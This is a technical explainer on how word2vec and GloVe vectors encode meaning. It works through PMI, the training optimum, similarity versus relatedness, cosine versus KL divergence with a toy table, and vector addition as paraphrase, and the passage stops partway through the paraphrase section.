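# Semantic relations in the geometry of word vectors, and in other learned representations

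## How word vectors are learned from neighbouring words

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a program learns for a word from a large body of text. Words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "feline", can have unrelated spellings, so these numbers give a computer a better way to compare meanings than letters do. The numbers can serve as coordinates, so that each word becomes a point with a distance and a direction to every other word. In the 1990s researchers built such lists by counting words. The two methods that made word vectors popular, word2vec in 2013 and GloVe in 2014, instead adjust the numbers until they predict which words occur near each other. Both give each word one fixed vector, whereas today's large language models compute a new vector each time a word occurs, depending on the sentence. This makes word2vec and GloVe the simplest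 place to study how vectors come to reflect meaning.

Words with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave phrases their own vectors and found that "chess grandmaster" was nearest to "chess master" in one of their models. The neighbours depend on the training method. The phrase nearest to the astronaut "Alan Bean" was "Rebbeca Naomi" in the same model, but "moonwalker" in a second model trained differently. Adding two vectors surprisingly often gives a vector close to a word related to both. The sum of "Czech" and "currency" is closest to "koruna", the name of the Czech currency, though the sum of "Russian" and "river" is closest to "Moscow", with "Volga River" second.

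Word pairs that share a relation have similar differences between their vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and got a vector very close to "queen", so the four words form a rough parallelogram. Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, which they had trained on broadcast news, so the parallelogram is not specific to word2vec.

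Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near which others, two words at a time. Neither is trained to produce sums or parallelograms, so if the vectors for four words form a parallelogram, the cause must lie in those pairwise statistics or in the way training compresses them.

### The distributional hypothesis

All these methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. The American linguist Zellig Harris argued for it in 1954 with an example that Brunila and LaViolette retell in *What company do words keep?* (2022). "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs, so a reader who knew none of these words could still work out from the text which two mean nearly the same. Harris stated the general claim as a matter of degree: "difference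 of meaning correlates with difference of distribution" (quoted in Sahlgren, *The distributional hypothesis*). As Sahlgren points out, this does not settle which surroundings to count, or what kind of difference in meaning the counts will reveal.

Textbooks often sum up the hypothesis with a line from the British linguist J. R. Firth, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, illustrated it with the word "ass", which habitually follows "you silly" and "don't be such an". For Firth, these habitual neighbours were one level of meaning among several, and a full account also covered the speakers, the objects around them and the effect of what they said. Harris wanted a linguistics that needed nothing outside the text. Word vectors follow Harris's programme, even when their makers quote Firth, because they are learned from text alone. But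 Harris accepted that words can share surroundings without sharing a meaning, as "pole" and "Pole" do after "bumped into a".

Sahlgren also separates two ways text can link words. In "the wolf is hungry", "wolf" and "hungry" co-occur. "Hungry" and "thirsty" may seldom appear together, but either fits the same gap in the sentence, so they share neighbours. A table of counts records directly which words co-occur, and comparing two of its rows shows whether those two words share neighbours.

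### From counts to PMI

To make such a table, a program slides a window along the text. The word in the middle is the target word, and the words within a few positions on either side are its context words. If the window covers two words on each side, the target "king" in "the old king wore a crown" has the context words "the", "old", "wore" and "a". Each pair of a target word and a context word counts as one co-occurrence.

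Dividing the counts for one target word by their total gives the probability of each context word, given that the target is present. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, call the full set of these probabilities the distribution that the word induces. On their own the probabilities mislead, because "the" is a common neighbour of almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words co-occur with how often they would do so by chance:

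$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

Here p(c | w) is the probability of the context word c near the target w, and p(c) is its probability among all context words. If we multiply both by p(w), the probability of the target, the fraction becomes the actual rate of co-occurrence divided by the rate expected by chance. PMI is positive when the context word is more common near the target than elsewhere, negative when it is less common, and zero when the target makes no difference. Church and Hanks (1990) brought the measure into language processing in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. A word's PMI vector lists its PMI values with every context word, in a fixed order.

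As a toy example, suppose the only context words are "he", "she", "crown" and "bread", and each makes up a quarter of all context words in the text. Suppose also that five target words have the context-word distributions below.

| Target word | he | she | crown | bread | PMI vector (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.47, −0.92, 0, 0) |
| woman | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (−0.92, 0.47, 0, 0) |
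| royal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | (0, 0, 0.59, −1.61) |
| king | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | (0.47, −0.92, 0.59, −1.61) |
| queen | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | (−0.92, 0.47, 0.59, −1.61) |

In this invented example, "he" makes up 0.40 of the neighbours of "man" but only 0.25 of the whole text, so the first entry for "man" is log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. With these five words alone, "crown" would have a frequency above 0.25, so the other words in the vocabulary must appear near "bread" more often.

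The difference between two vectors is their offset. The offset from "man" to "king" is (0, 0, 0.59, −1.61). The offset from "woman" to "queen" is the same, and it also happens to equal the vector for "royal". With real text, the matches are never this exact.

To compare two vectors, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It starts from the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and divides that by the lengths of both vectors:

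$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. "King" scores 0.86 with "royal" and 0.52 with "queen". "Man" and "woman" score −0.81, which is unrealistically low because two of the four contexts are pronouns. In real text the two words share many neighbours that have nothing to do with gender.

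KL divergence compares the induced distributions directly. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over the context words, with each word weighted by its probability under P. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and its value can change when they are swapped. For example, it is 0.18 from "king" to "man" and 0.26 from "man" to "king".

Eigenvectors split a square table of numbers into separate patterns, most neatly when the table is symmetric, meaning that each row matches the corresponding column. The dot products of the PMI vectors for "man" and "woman" form a small symmetric table, with 1.06 for each word with itself and −0.86 between the two. Multiplying this table by the list (1, −1) gives the same list multiplied by 1.92. A list that a table only multiplies by a single number is an eigenvector, and that number is its eigenvalue. The table's other eigenvector is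 (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 0.20. Together the two patterns rebuild the whole table, and nearly all of it comes from the contrast between "man" and "woman", which has the much larger eigenvalue.

### Training word2vec

Word2vec has several variants. From here on, the name refers to the most common one, the skip-gram model with negative sampling. An earlier version of skip-gram predicted each context word from the target word by assigning a probability to every word in the vocabulary, which required summing over a hundred thousand to ten million terms at each step. Negative sampling takes much less computation because the model only has to classify whether a pair of words came from the text or was generated by the program.

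Every word has two vectors, **w** for when it is the target and **c** for when it is a context word. Training takes a real pair from the text, say "king" and "crown", and then pairs "king" with *k* random words. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words suit small datasets and 2 to 5 are enough for large ones. For each pair the model takes the dot product **w**·**c** and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is its estimate that the pair is real. The loss for one real pair and its random companions **c**₁ to **c**ₖ is

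$$-\log\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the real pair a high probability, and the sum is small when it gives the random pairs low probabilities. After each example, training adjusts the vectors slightly to lower the loss. The target vector moves towards the context vector of its real neighbour and away from those of the random words, and it moves further when the model's estimate was more wrong. After training, users normally keep the target vectors and discard the context vectors.

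Two adjustments for frequency improve the results. The program draws its random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat better chance of being drawn. Mikolov and colleagues tried several alternatives and found that this worked clearly better than using unadjusted frequency or giving every word an equal chance. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words, on the grounds that seeing "France" near "the" again teaches the model very little. At the usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

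### The optimum of word2vec

It is easy to see roughly why this should place similar words together: words with the same neighbours get pulled towards the same context vectors. In 2014, however, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, remarked that they knew of no formal proof of this. They asked instead what value each dot product would reach if training went perfectly, and the answer was

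$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

The argument is short. Write #(w,c) for the number of times a pair occurs in the text, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs that contain each word, and |D| for the number of pairs altogether. The program makes *k* random pairs for each of the #(w) real ones, and if it draws words by plain frequency, a fraction #(c)/|D| of them will contain c. So it should produce the pair (w,c) about *k*·#(w)·#(c)/|D| times by accident. Call this number N, and let x stand for **w**·**c**. Everything in the total loss that depends on x is then

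$$-\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)-N\log\sigma(-x)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives #(w,c)·σ(−x) = N·σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) is just e^x, the best x is the logarithm of #(w,c)/N, the ratio of real to accidental pairs, and writing N out in full turns this into PMI minus log *k*. In the toy table, suppose that "king" has 1,000 real neighbours and *k* is 5. The text supplies 450 pairs with "crown" and the random draws about 1,250. The best dot product is log(450/1,250) = −1.02, which is the PMI of 0.59 minus log 5, or 1.61. (With the 3/4 power, the p(c) inside PMI changes to match.)

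The shift, log *k*, is a by-product of how many random pairs the program makes for each real one. It is the same for every pair of words and has nothing to do with their meaning, and Allen and Hospedales call it a detrimental artefact. It is not small compared with typical PMI values. Subtracting 1.61 from every entry in the toy table would change the cosine between "man" and "woman" from −0.81 to 0.85. The shift does not affect an offset, because the constant cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, but a sum of two vectors contains it twice. Levy and Goldberg, however, found that word2vec scored better on tests of similarity and analogy with a *k* of 5 or 15 than with a *k* of 1. Both findings can be right, because a larger *k* also provides more random pairs to train on, and their comparison changed the shift and the number of random pairs at the same time.

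The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. That would require vectors with about as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, well over 100,000, but in practice they have between 100 and 1,000. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with *k* at 1, the loss ended 31% above its minimum for vectors of 100 numbers and 7% above it for vectors of 1,000. A pair's weight in the loss grows with how often it occurs, whether in the text or by random pairing, so a model with too few dimensions fits frequent pairs best. Word2vec therefore only approximates the formula, though this doesn't establish how few dimensions suffice for the geometry.

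Pairs that never co-occur cause a different problem, since their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. A common remedy replaces every negative value with zero, which in the toy table would erase the fact that "king" and "bread" co-occur less often than chance would predict. Levy and Goldberg defend it by arguing that people think of positive associations, such as "Canada" and "snow", much more easily than negative ones. When they subtracted the shift and then applied this remedy, the resulting long vectors came within a ten-thousandth of a percent of the minimum loss. Yet word2vec's own vectors, which were much further from the minimum, did better on grammatical analogies, so a lower loss does not always mean more useful vectors.

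The formula also shows why each word needs two vectors. If **w** and **c** were equal, as some theories assume for convenience, the PMI table (leaving the shift aside) would consist of the dot products of one set of vectors with itself, and such a table never has a negative eigenvalue. Allen and Hospedales point out that PMI tables from typical text do have negative eigenvalues.

### GloVe

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the counts instead of from a guessing game. Their motivating example compares "ice" with "steam". In a text of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios were close to 1. Ratios of probabilities thus pick out the words that tell the two apart, and since a ratio becomes a difference once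 one takes logarithms, they proposed fitting vectors to the logarithms of the counts. Writing X for the number of times a target word and a context word co-occur, GloVe minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

$$f(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}+b_w+b_c-\log X\bigr)^2$$

The biases, b_w and b_c, are single numbers that the model learns for each word alongside its vectors. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) up to a count of 100 and 1 above that, so a pair that occurs once has about 3% of the weight of one that occurs a hundred times. A pair that never occurs has zero weight, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Word2vec does learn from absent pairs, because its random draws often include them.

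Pennington and colleagues used a window of ten words on each side and let a neighbour *d* positions away add 1/*d* to the count. Narrow windows did better on grammatical analogies and wide ones on analogies of meaning, presumably because grammar depends mostly on the nearest words. They also added both sets of vectors together, which usually helped a little.

The loss reaches zero when **w**·**c** + b_w + b_c = log X for every pair that occurs. Apart from a constant, log X is the PMI of the two words plus the logarithms of their separate frequencies. If the biases matched those logarithms, the dot product would again be PMI, but without a shift that depends on *k*. The biases can take other values, however, so GloVe can reach solutions that word2vec cannot. Allen and Hospedales conjecture that GloVe's parallelograms have the same source as word2vec's, perhaps in a weaker form. The extra freedom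 seems to matter little on practical tasks. Pennington and colleagues reported that GloVe beat word2vec, but Allen (2022) reviewed several later comparisons in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* and judged the two about equal, with word2vec perhaps slightly ahead.

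## Similarity and relatedness as closeness between vectors

"Coffee" and "cup" are related because they belong to the same theme, but they are not similar, because one is a drink and the other is a container, and neither word could replace the other in a sentence. "Cup" and "mug" are similar. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) contrast "car" and "bike", which are similar, with "car" and "petrol", which are only related.

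Similarity and relatedness tend to go together. Across roughly 72,000 pairs of words that people associate with each other, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the strength of the association and the closeness of the words in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that sorts words into categories. But more than a tenth of the pairs, such as "refrigerator" and "food", were far apart in WordNet. It can therefore be easy to confuse similarity with relatedness when using a single number to measure how close two vectors are.

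### PMI for relatedness, KL divergence for similarity

*What the Vec?* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) ties similarity and relatedness to different quantities. By its definition, two words are related if their PMI, a single entry of a PMI vector, is positive. In the toy table, "king" is related to "crown" (0.59) but not to "bread" (−1.61).

Similarity needs the whole vector. If we subtract one PMI vector from another, the overall frequency of each context word cancels:

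$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_1,c)-\mathrm{PMI}(w_2,c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid w_1)}{p(c\mid w_2)}$$

Each entry of the difference is the logarithm of how many times more common a context word is near the first word than near the second. Averaging the entries, with each context word weighted by its probability near the first word, gives exactly the KL divergence from the first word to the second:

$$\sum_c p(c\mid w_1)\,\log\frac{p(c\mid w_1)}{p(c\mid w_2)}$$

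A low value means that the words have nearly the same neighbours, so one could usually stand in for the other.

The divergence between "man" and "king" depends on the direction because each direction uses different weights. The offset from "man" to "king" is (0, 0, 0.588, −1.609), and with the weights of "king" the sum is 0.45 × 0.588 − 0.05 × 1.609 = 0.184. In the other direction, the signs flip and the weights are those of "man", so the sum is 0.25 × 1.609 − 0.25 × 0.588 = 0.255. The second sum is larger because the two words differ most in how often they occur near "bread", which makes up a quarter of the neighbours of "man" but a twentieth of those of "king".

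The divergence also means something different in each direction. As Allen explains, the divergence from A to B is low when B occurs in every context where A does, even if B also occurs in others. The divergence from B to A is low when B occurs only in contexts where A does, even if it doesn't occur in all of them.

Because probabilities must add up to 1, the possible PMI vectors form a curved surface. Allen and colleagues prove that a word's induced distribution, treated as a vector, is perpendicular to this surface at the word's point. The KL divergence from one word to another is then proportional to the second word's distance from the plane tangent to the surface at the first. This plane tilts differently at each word, so the divergence generally changes when the two words are swapped.

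Trained vectors show traces of both similarity and relatedness. The dot product of one word's target vector and another word's context vector approximates the two words' PMI, so comparing target with context vectors should pick out related words, while comparing two target vectors should pick out similar ones. Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018) found this pattern when they compared cosines with human judgements. For "house", comparing target vectors gave "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", while comparing target with context vectors gave "barn", "residence", "estate" and "kitchen".

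However, the KL divergence is exact only for full PMI vectors. A trained vector has a few hundred numbers that no longer correspond to individual context words, so there are no probabilities to weight them by. Adding up the entries of an offset between trained vectors gives a sum of log ratios with the same weights for every pair of words, which only loosely resembles a KL divergence. In practice, people use cosine similarity.

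### Why cosine can disagree

Cosine does not measure the same thing, as four pairs from the toy table show.

| Pair | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | Straight-line distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, royal | 0.096 | 0.112 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| king, man | 0.184 | 0.255 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| king, queen | 0.416 | 0.416 | 1.96 | 0.52 |
| man, woman | 0.416 | 0.416 | 1.96 | −0.81 |

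"King" and "queen" differ just as "man" and "woman" do, by 1.39 on "he" and −1.39 on "she", so the two pairs have the same divergences and distances. Their cosines are far apart because a dot product also depends on what the two words share. "King" and "queen" are both unusually common near "crown" and unusually rare near "bread", which adds 2.94 to their dot product and outweighs the −0.86 from the pronouns. "Man" and "woman" have zeros for "crown" and "bread", so their dot product is −0.86.

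Cosine similarity depends on what two words have in common, which subtracting their vectors removes. More precisely, it depends on how the two words' contexts differ from ordinary text, because a PMI vector of all zeros belongs to a word whose presence doesn't change which words appear around it. Cosine can therefore rank a word's neighbours differently from KL divergence. By KL divergence, "man" is much closer to "king" than "queen" is, but by cosine the two are about equally close to "king".

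Allen and colleagues concede that neither straight-line distance nor cosine has an obvious meaning here, but they defend cosine with an argument about themes. Words that belong to a theme, such as royalty, tend to co-occur, so two words that share the theme have raised PMI values with the same context words. The more of these associations two words share, the smaller the angle between their PMI vectors, and trained vectors should keep some of this pattern.

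The argument seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't establish how much the angle should narrow or why the angle is a better measure than any other. It also makes similarity the extreme case of relatedness, so words with enough shared associations should end up similar. In his later thesis, Allen separated words that directly make each other more likely to occur, such as "hot" and "dog", from words that share a theme, such as "milk" and "cheese". He still counted cosine among the heuristics that lack a justification.

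### Human ratings

The usual test of closeness starts with people rating pairs of words. Researchers rank the pairs by average rating and again by cosine, then compute the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For years the most popular set of ratings was WordSim-353, which covers 353 word pairs. Raters scored the similarity of each pair, but their instructions described the top of the scale as "VERY closely related". They gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, a higher score than "car" and "train". A model that correctly treated coffee and cup as dissimilar would therefore agree less with the ratings.

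Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to separate similarity from relatedness. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first word that came to mind, and added 99 pairs with no such association. They showed 500 native English speakers that "car" and "tyre" are related but not similar, then asked them to rate the pairs for similarity. To check whether these instructions mattered, they had another 100 people use them to rate WordSim-353. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 on the subset chosen for similarity, but at only 0.38 on the subset chosen for relatedness.

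The models of the time did much worse on the new test. One had reached 0.71 on WordSim-353, above the average correlation of 0.61 between two human raters. On SimLex-999, the models scored between 0.10 and 0.41, with skip-gram the best, while two raters agreed at 0.67. All the neural models that Hill and colleagues tested did worse still on the 333 pairs with the strongest associations, which suggests that relatedness was misleading them. (Comparing a model with a pair of raters is generous to the model, since the average of many ratings is less noisy than one person's. A single rater correlated with the WordSim average at 0.76.)

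The kind of context used in training affects whether closeness between word vectors reflects similarity or relatedness. Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec on the same 10 billion words with several kinds of context. Some versions used windows of one, five or ten words on each side of the target word. Another used syntactic contexts, which are the words that the target depends on grammatically or that depend on it, each labelled with the relation. In "the lion in the old zoo slept", "lion" would have the context "subject of slept", however many words stand between them. The last version used substitutes, which are words that a language model predicts are likely to fill the target's place.

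The nearest neighbours of "playing" show the effect:

| Context | Five nearest words to "playing" |
|---|---|
| Ten words on each side | played, play, plays, professionally, player |
| Syntactic | play, played, understudying, caddying, plays |
| Substitutes | singing, rehearsing, performing, composing, running |

On the relatedness subset of WordSim-353, the widest window did best, and syntactic contexts and substitutes did much worse. On SimLex-999 and the similarity subset, syntactic contexts did best. The similarity subset is weak evidence on its own because it contains no pairs that are related but dissimilar, so a model that captures only relatedness could do well on it. SimLex-999 does contain such pairs, and Hill and colleagues also found that syntactic contexts helped on it.

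Evidence is mixed for the common claim that narrow windows favour similarity. When Hill and colleagues cut skip-gram's window from ten words to two, its SimLex-999 score barely rose. With an older method based on compressed counts, the wider window was slightly better. Narrow windows did help with verbs and adjectives, perhaps because the words right next to a verb or adjective are often the ones it depends on grammatically. Overall, widening the window clearly adds relatedness, but narrowing it is a poor substitute for using grammatical relations as context.

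### Opposites

Opposites often fit the same gaps in a sentence. In Melamud and colleagues' example, "I love my job", plausible replacements for "love" include "quit", "hate" and "lost". If similarity means having the same neighbours, "love" and "hate" are quite similar, and a low KL divergence between them is correct.

Human raters score opposites as dissimilar when the instructions point them towards synonyms. In SimLex-999, "smart" and "dumb" scored 0.60 out of 10, and "shrink" and "grow" scored 0.23. The instructions for WordSim-353, by contrast, told raters to count opposites as similar. Vectors that place opposites close together can therefore agree with one benchmark and contradict the other. The distribution of neighbouring words directly measures only how interchangeable two words are in text, which is different from whether they mean the same thing.

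Every model that Hill and colleagues tested by part of speech did better on adjectives than on nouns or verbs, even though so many adjectives sit on a scale, such as the one from "freezing" to "hot", that one might expect them to be the hardest. It's not clear why. Raters also agreed with one another most about adjectives, which makes a high score easier to reach, and the test has only 111 adjective pairs.

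### Several senses, and judgements that no distance can match

Word2vec and GloVe give an ambiguous word one vector for all its senses. Suppose that half the occurrences of "mole" have the same neighbours as "spy" and the other half the same neighbours as "shrew". The induced distribution of "mole" over context words is the average of those of "spy" and "shrew". Every context word is therefore at least half as likely near "mole" as near "spy", so the KL divergence from "spy" to "mole" is at most log 2, or about 0.69. The same limit applies from "shrew" to "mole", but not between "spy" and "shrew" in either direction, or from "mole" to "spy".

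SimLex-999 hardly tests this problem. Hill and colleagues showed raters each pair without a surrounding sentence, reasoning that the second word usually makes clear which sense of the first is meant. But the model's vector for the first word stays the same regardless of the second word.

Ambiguity is also one reason human judgements don't behave like distances. A distance is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that people's judgements break both rules. His participants considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly alike. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*,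 found the same pattern in word associations. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle".

Cosine is symmetric, so it cannot reproduce the first effect. It also obeys a version of the triangle inequality, because the angle between A and C can be no larger than the sum of the angles from A to B and from B to C. If both of those pairs have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between A and C must be at least 0.62. If both have a cosine of 0.7, the minimum is just below zero, so the rule only constrains words that are very close. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, nevertheless found that these constraints kept word2vec and GloVe from matching important features of human associations. A topic model, which describes each word by the probabilities of the topics it appears in, did reproduce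 the asymmetries.

KL divergence doesn't have to follow either rule. In the toy table it is 0.10 from "queen" to "royal" and 0.11 from "royal" to "king", but 0.42 from "queen" to "king", twice the sum of the two steps. So the failure comes from using cosine or straight-line distance, and a measure computed from the statistics behind the vectors could in principle avoid it. The asymmetries of KL divergence may also run in the same direction as people's, since in the case of the ambiguous word, the divergence is smaller from a word with narrow uses to a word with broad uses than in the opposite direction.

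### Frequency and a shared direction

Rare words distort closeness in PMI vectors. If two words are expected to co-occur 0.01 times in a text by chance but co-occur once, their PMI is log 100, or 4.6, far above anything in the toy table. A cosine gives that entry full weight, even though it rests on a single co-occurrence. A KL divergence would multiply it by the probability of the context word given the target, so a context word that appeared only once near a common target would add little. This problem affects word2vec less, because its training gives little weight to rare pairs.

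Another distortion affects all the words at once. According to Allen's review, Mimno and Thompson (2017) found in *The Strange Geometry of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* that word2vec's target vectors mostly point in roughly the same direction. The context vectors tend to point away from them, and this arrangement depends strongly on *k*, the number of random pairs for each real pair.

A direction shared by all the vectors raises the cosine between unrelated words. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.192 for GloVe and 0.059 for word2vec in random samples of 2,000 vectors. If every vector were the sum of one common part and an unrelated part of its own, 0.192 would mean that the common part made up about a fifth of each vector's squared length. The effect is small for word2vec in this sample, which suggests that it varies a good deal with the settings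 and the text.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average vector from every word's vector. This leaves the offsets between words unchanged, because the average cancels, but it can change every cosine. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) also removed the few directions along which the vectors vary most, which partly reflected word frequency. The adjusted vectors matched human similarity ratings better.

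Whitening also rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. In the 2026 measurements it brought the average cosine close to zero. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) notes that the ordinary average gives a word that occurs ten times in a text the same weight as "the". It weights each word by its frequency instead, and the resulting vectors did well on standard tests of sentence similarity. All these repairs improve cosine by moving the origin or rescaling the space, so a cosine reported without them depends partly on where training happened to put the origin.

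### Cosines that training leaves open

A further objection is that the training loss doesn't determine the cosine between two words' target vectors, because it depends only on the dot products between target and context vectors. For example, two words with the target vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we double the first number in every target vector and halve the first number in every context vector, the dot products between target and context vectors stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two words now have the target vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6. Halving the first number in the target vectors and doubling it in the context vectors would instead make the cosine −0.6.

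In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analyze cosines in recommender systems that learn one vector for each user and one for each product. These models usually include a penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, the dimensions of one set can be stretched and those of the other shrunk to compensate, so the cosines are arbitrary. With as many dimensions as products, one permitted stretching makes the cosine between any two different products zero. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are good measures of similarity.

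They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 products that belonged to five groups. With the first kind of penalty, several reasonable ways of stretching the same solution gave very different similarities between the products. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) had already made the basic point that such vectors can be stretched freely when there is no penalty, and that different penalties lead to different distances.

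The paper's mathematics covers only linear models, but word2vec's loss has the same freedom. The way training starts probably limits the problem in practice. Both sets of vectors begin near zero, and each update to one set is built from the other, which tends to keep them at a similar scale in every direction. That would explain why word2vec's cosines are useful even though the loss doesn't require them to be.

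*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that training causes the problem, not cosine. If every vector is kept at length 1 throughout training, stretching is impossible because it would change the lengths. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards does not help, since cosine already divides by length. The proof has a gap, because stretching one direction and shrinking another can leave the lengths of some vectors unchanged, but this is unlikely to work for thousands of words at once. The more serious limit is that the argument does not cover standard word2vec, which does not constrain the lengths of its vectors.

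*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) shows that training with cosine restricts what a model can learn through the length of its vectors. In the toy table, the vector for "king" is about twice as long as the one for "man" because "king" changes its surroundings more. Vectors of equal length could not represent that difference.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) replaces cosine with a measure that divides the dot product by the value it would have if both vectors' numbers were sorted by size. Two vectors then count as perfectly similar when their numbers rise and fall in the same order, even if the vectors point in different directions. Across 11 models, some of them with fixed word vectors, the measure matched human ratings of sentence similarity better than cosine did. But it makes the problem of arbitrary choices worse. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine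 unchanged but can change the order of the numbers, and word2vec's loss does not determine the rotation either.

Steck and colleagues suggest another solution, returning to the original space before comparing words. For word2vec, this would mean taking the dot product of a word's target vector with every context vector and adding back log *k*, which gives an approximate PMI vector. No stretching or rotation can affect the result. The PMI vector is as long as the vocabulary, so comparisons become slow, but each entry again corresponds to a particular context word. Together with the context words' overall frequencies, the entries give an approximate induced distribution, from which one could compute the KL divergence itself.

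## Paraphrase as addition of vectors

In research on word vectors, a paraphrase is one word that can stand in for a small set of words. For example, "koruna" paraphrases the set {"Czech", "currency"} if it could appear wherever those two words appear together. Restating a whole sentence in different words, the everyday meaning of paraphrase, is a separate problem that belongs with sentence encoders, because a set has no order or grammar.

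The theory of paraphrase is meant to explain why the sum of the vectors for "Czech" and "currency" is close to the vector for "koruna", and to predict when such a sum will not be close to the vector for the expected word.

### A first proof, for a vocabulary of equally common words

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, compare the distribution of context words near a single word with the distribution near a set of words. Ideally, the word has the same meaning as the set if each context word is as likely to appear near the word as near the whole set. Since this never holds exactly, they choose the word whose distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the set's.

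They analyse the earlier version of skip-gram, without negative sampling. In that model, the probability of a context word c near a target w is proportional to e^(**w**·**c**), and the neighbours of a word are independent of one another once the word is known. For a set of *m* target words, it follows that

$$p(c\mid w_1,\dots,w_m)\;\propto\;p(c)^{1-m}\,e^{(\mathbf{w}_1+\dots+\mathbf{w}_m)\cdot\mathbf{c}}$$

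The sum of the vectors appears in the exponent because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If all context words are equally common, the factor p(c)^(1−m) is the same for each and cancels when the distribution is normalized. The set then has the same distribution as a single word whose vector is the sum, so the KL divergence is zero.

In real text a few words are extremely common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Suppose two target words have no effect on which words appear near them, and "the" is a thousand times as common as "crown". Near both target words together, "the" should still be a thousand times as common, but adding their vectors multiplies the two predictions and makes it a million times as common. A plain sum omits the factor p(c)^(1−m), which corrects for this. Gittens and colleagues show that, in general, finding the paraphrase requires solving a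 system of non-linear equations.

They concede that equal frequencies are unrealistic, but point out that Mikolov and colleagues got more accurate sums after skipping many occurrences of common words, which brings the frequencies closer together.

Allen objects that the proof also overlooks negative sampling. Taking negative sampling into account removes the theory's need for equal frequencies, because word2vec with negative sampling approximates PMI, which already divides by each context word's overall frequency. For example, two words that don't affect their surroundings have PMI vectors of all zeros, which correctly add up to zeros.

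### The paraphrase lemma

Allen and Hospedales keep the idea of comparing induced distributions but tighten the definition. Some word always has the lowest KL divergence from a set, even if it is a poor match. They therefore require the two distributions to be close for every context word separately. Writing w* for the single word and W for the set, the paraphrase error for a context word c is

$$\rho_c=\log\frac{p(c\mid w_*)}{p(c\mid W)}$$

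and w* paraphrases W if this is small for every c. The probability p(c | W) describes the text around places where all the words of the set occur within the same window. The word and the set don't have to be equally common, so a rare word can paraphrase a common combination.

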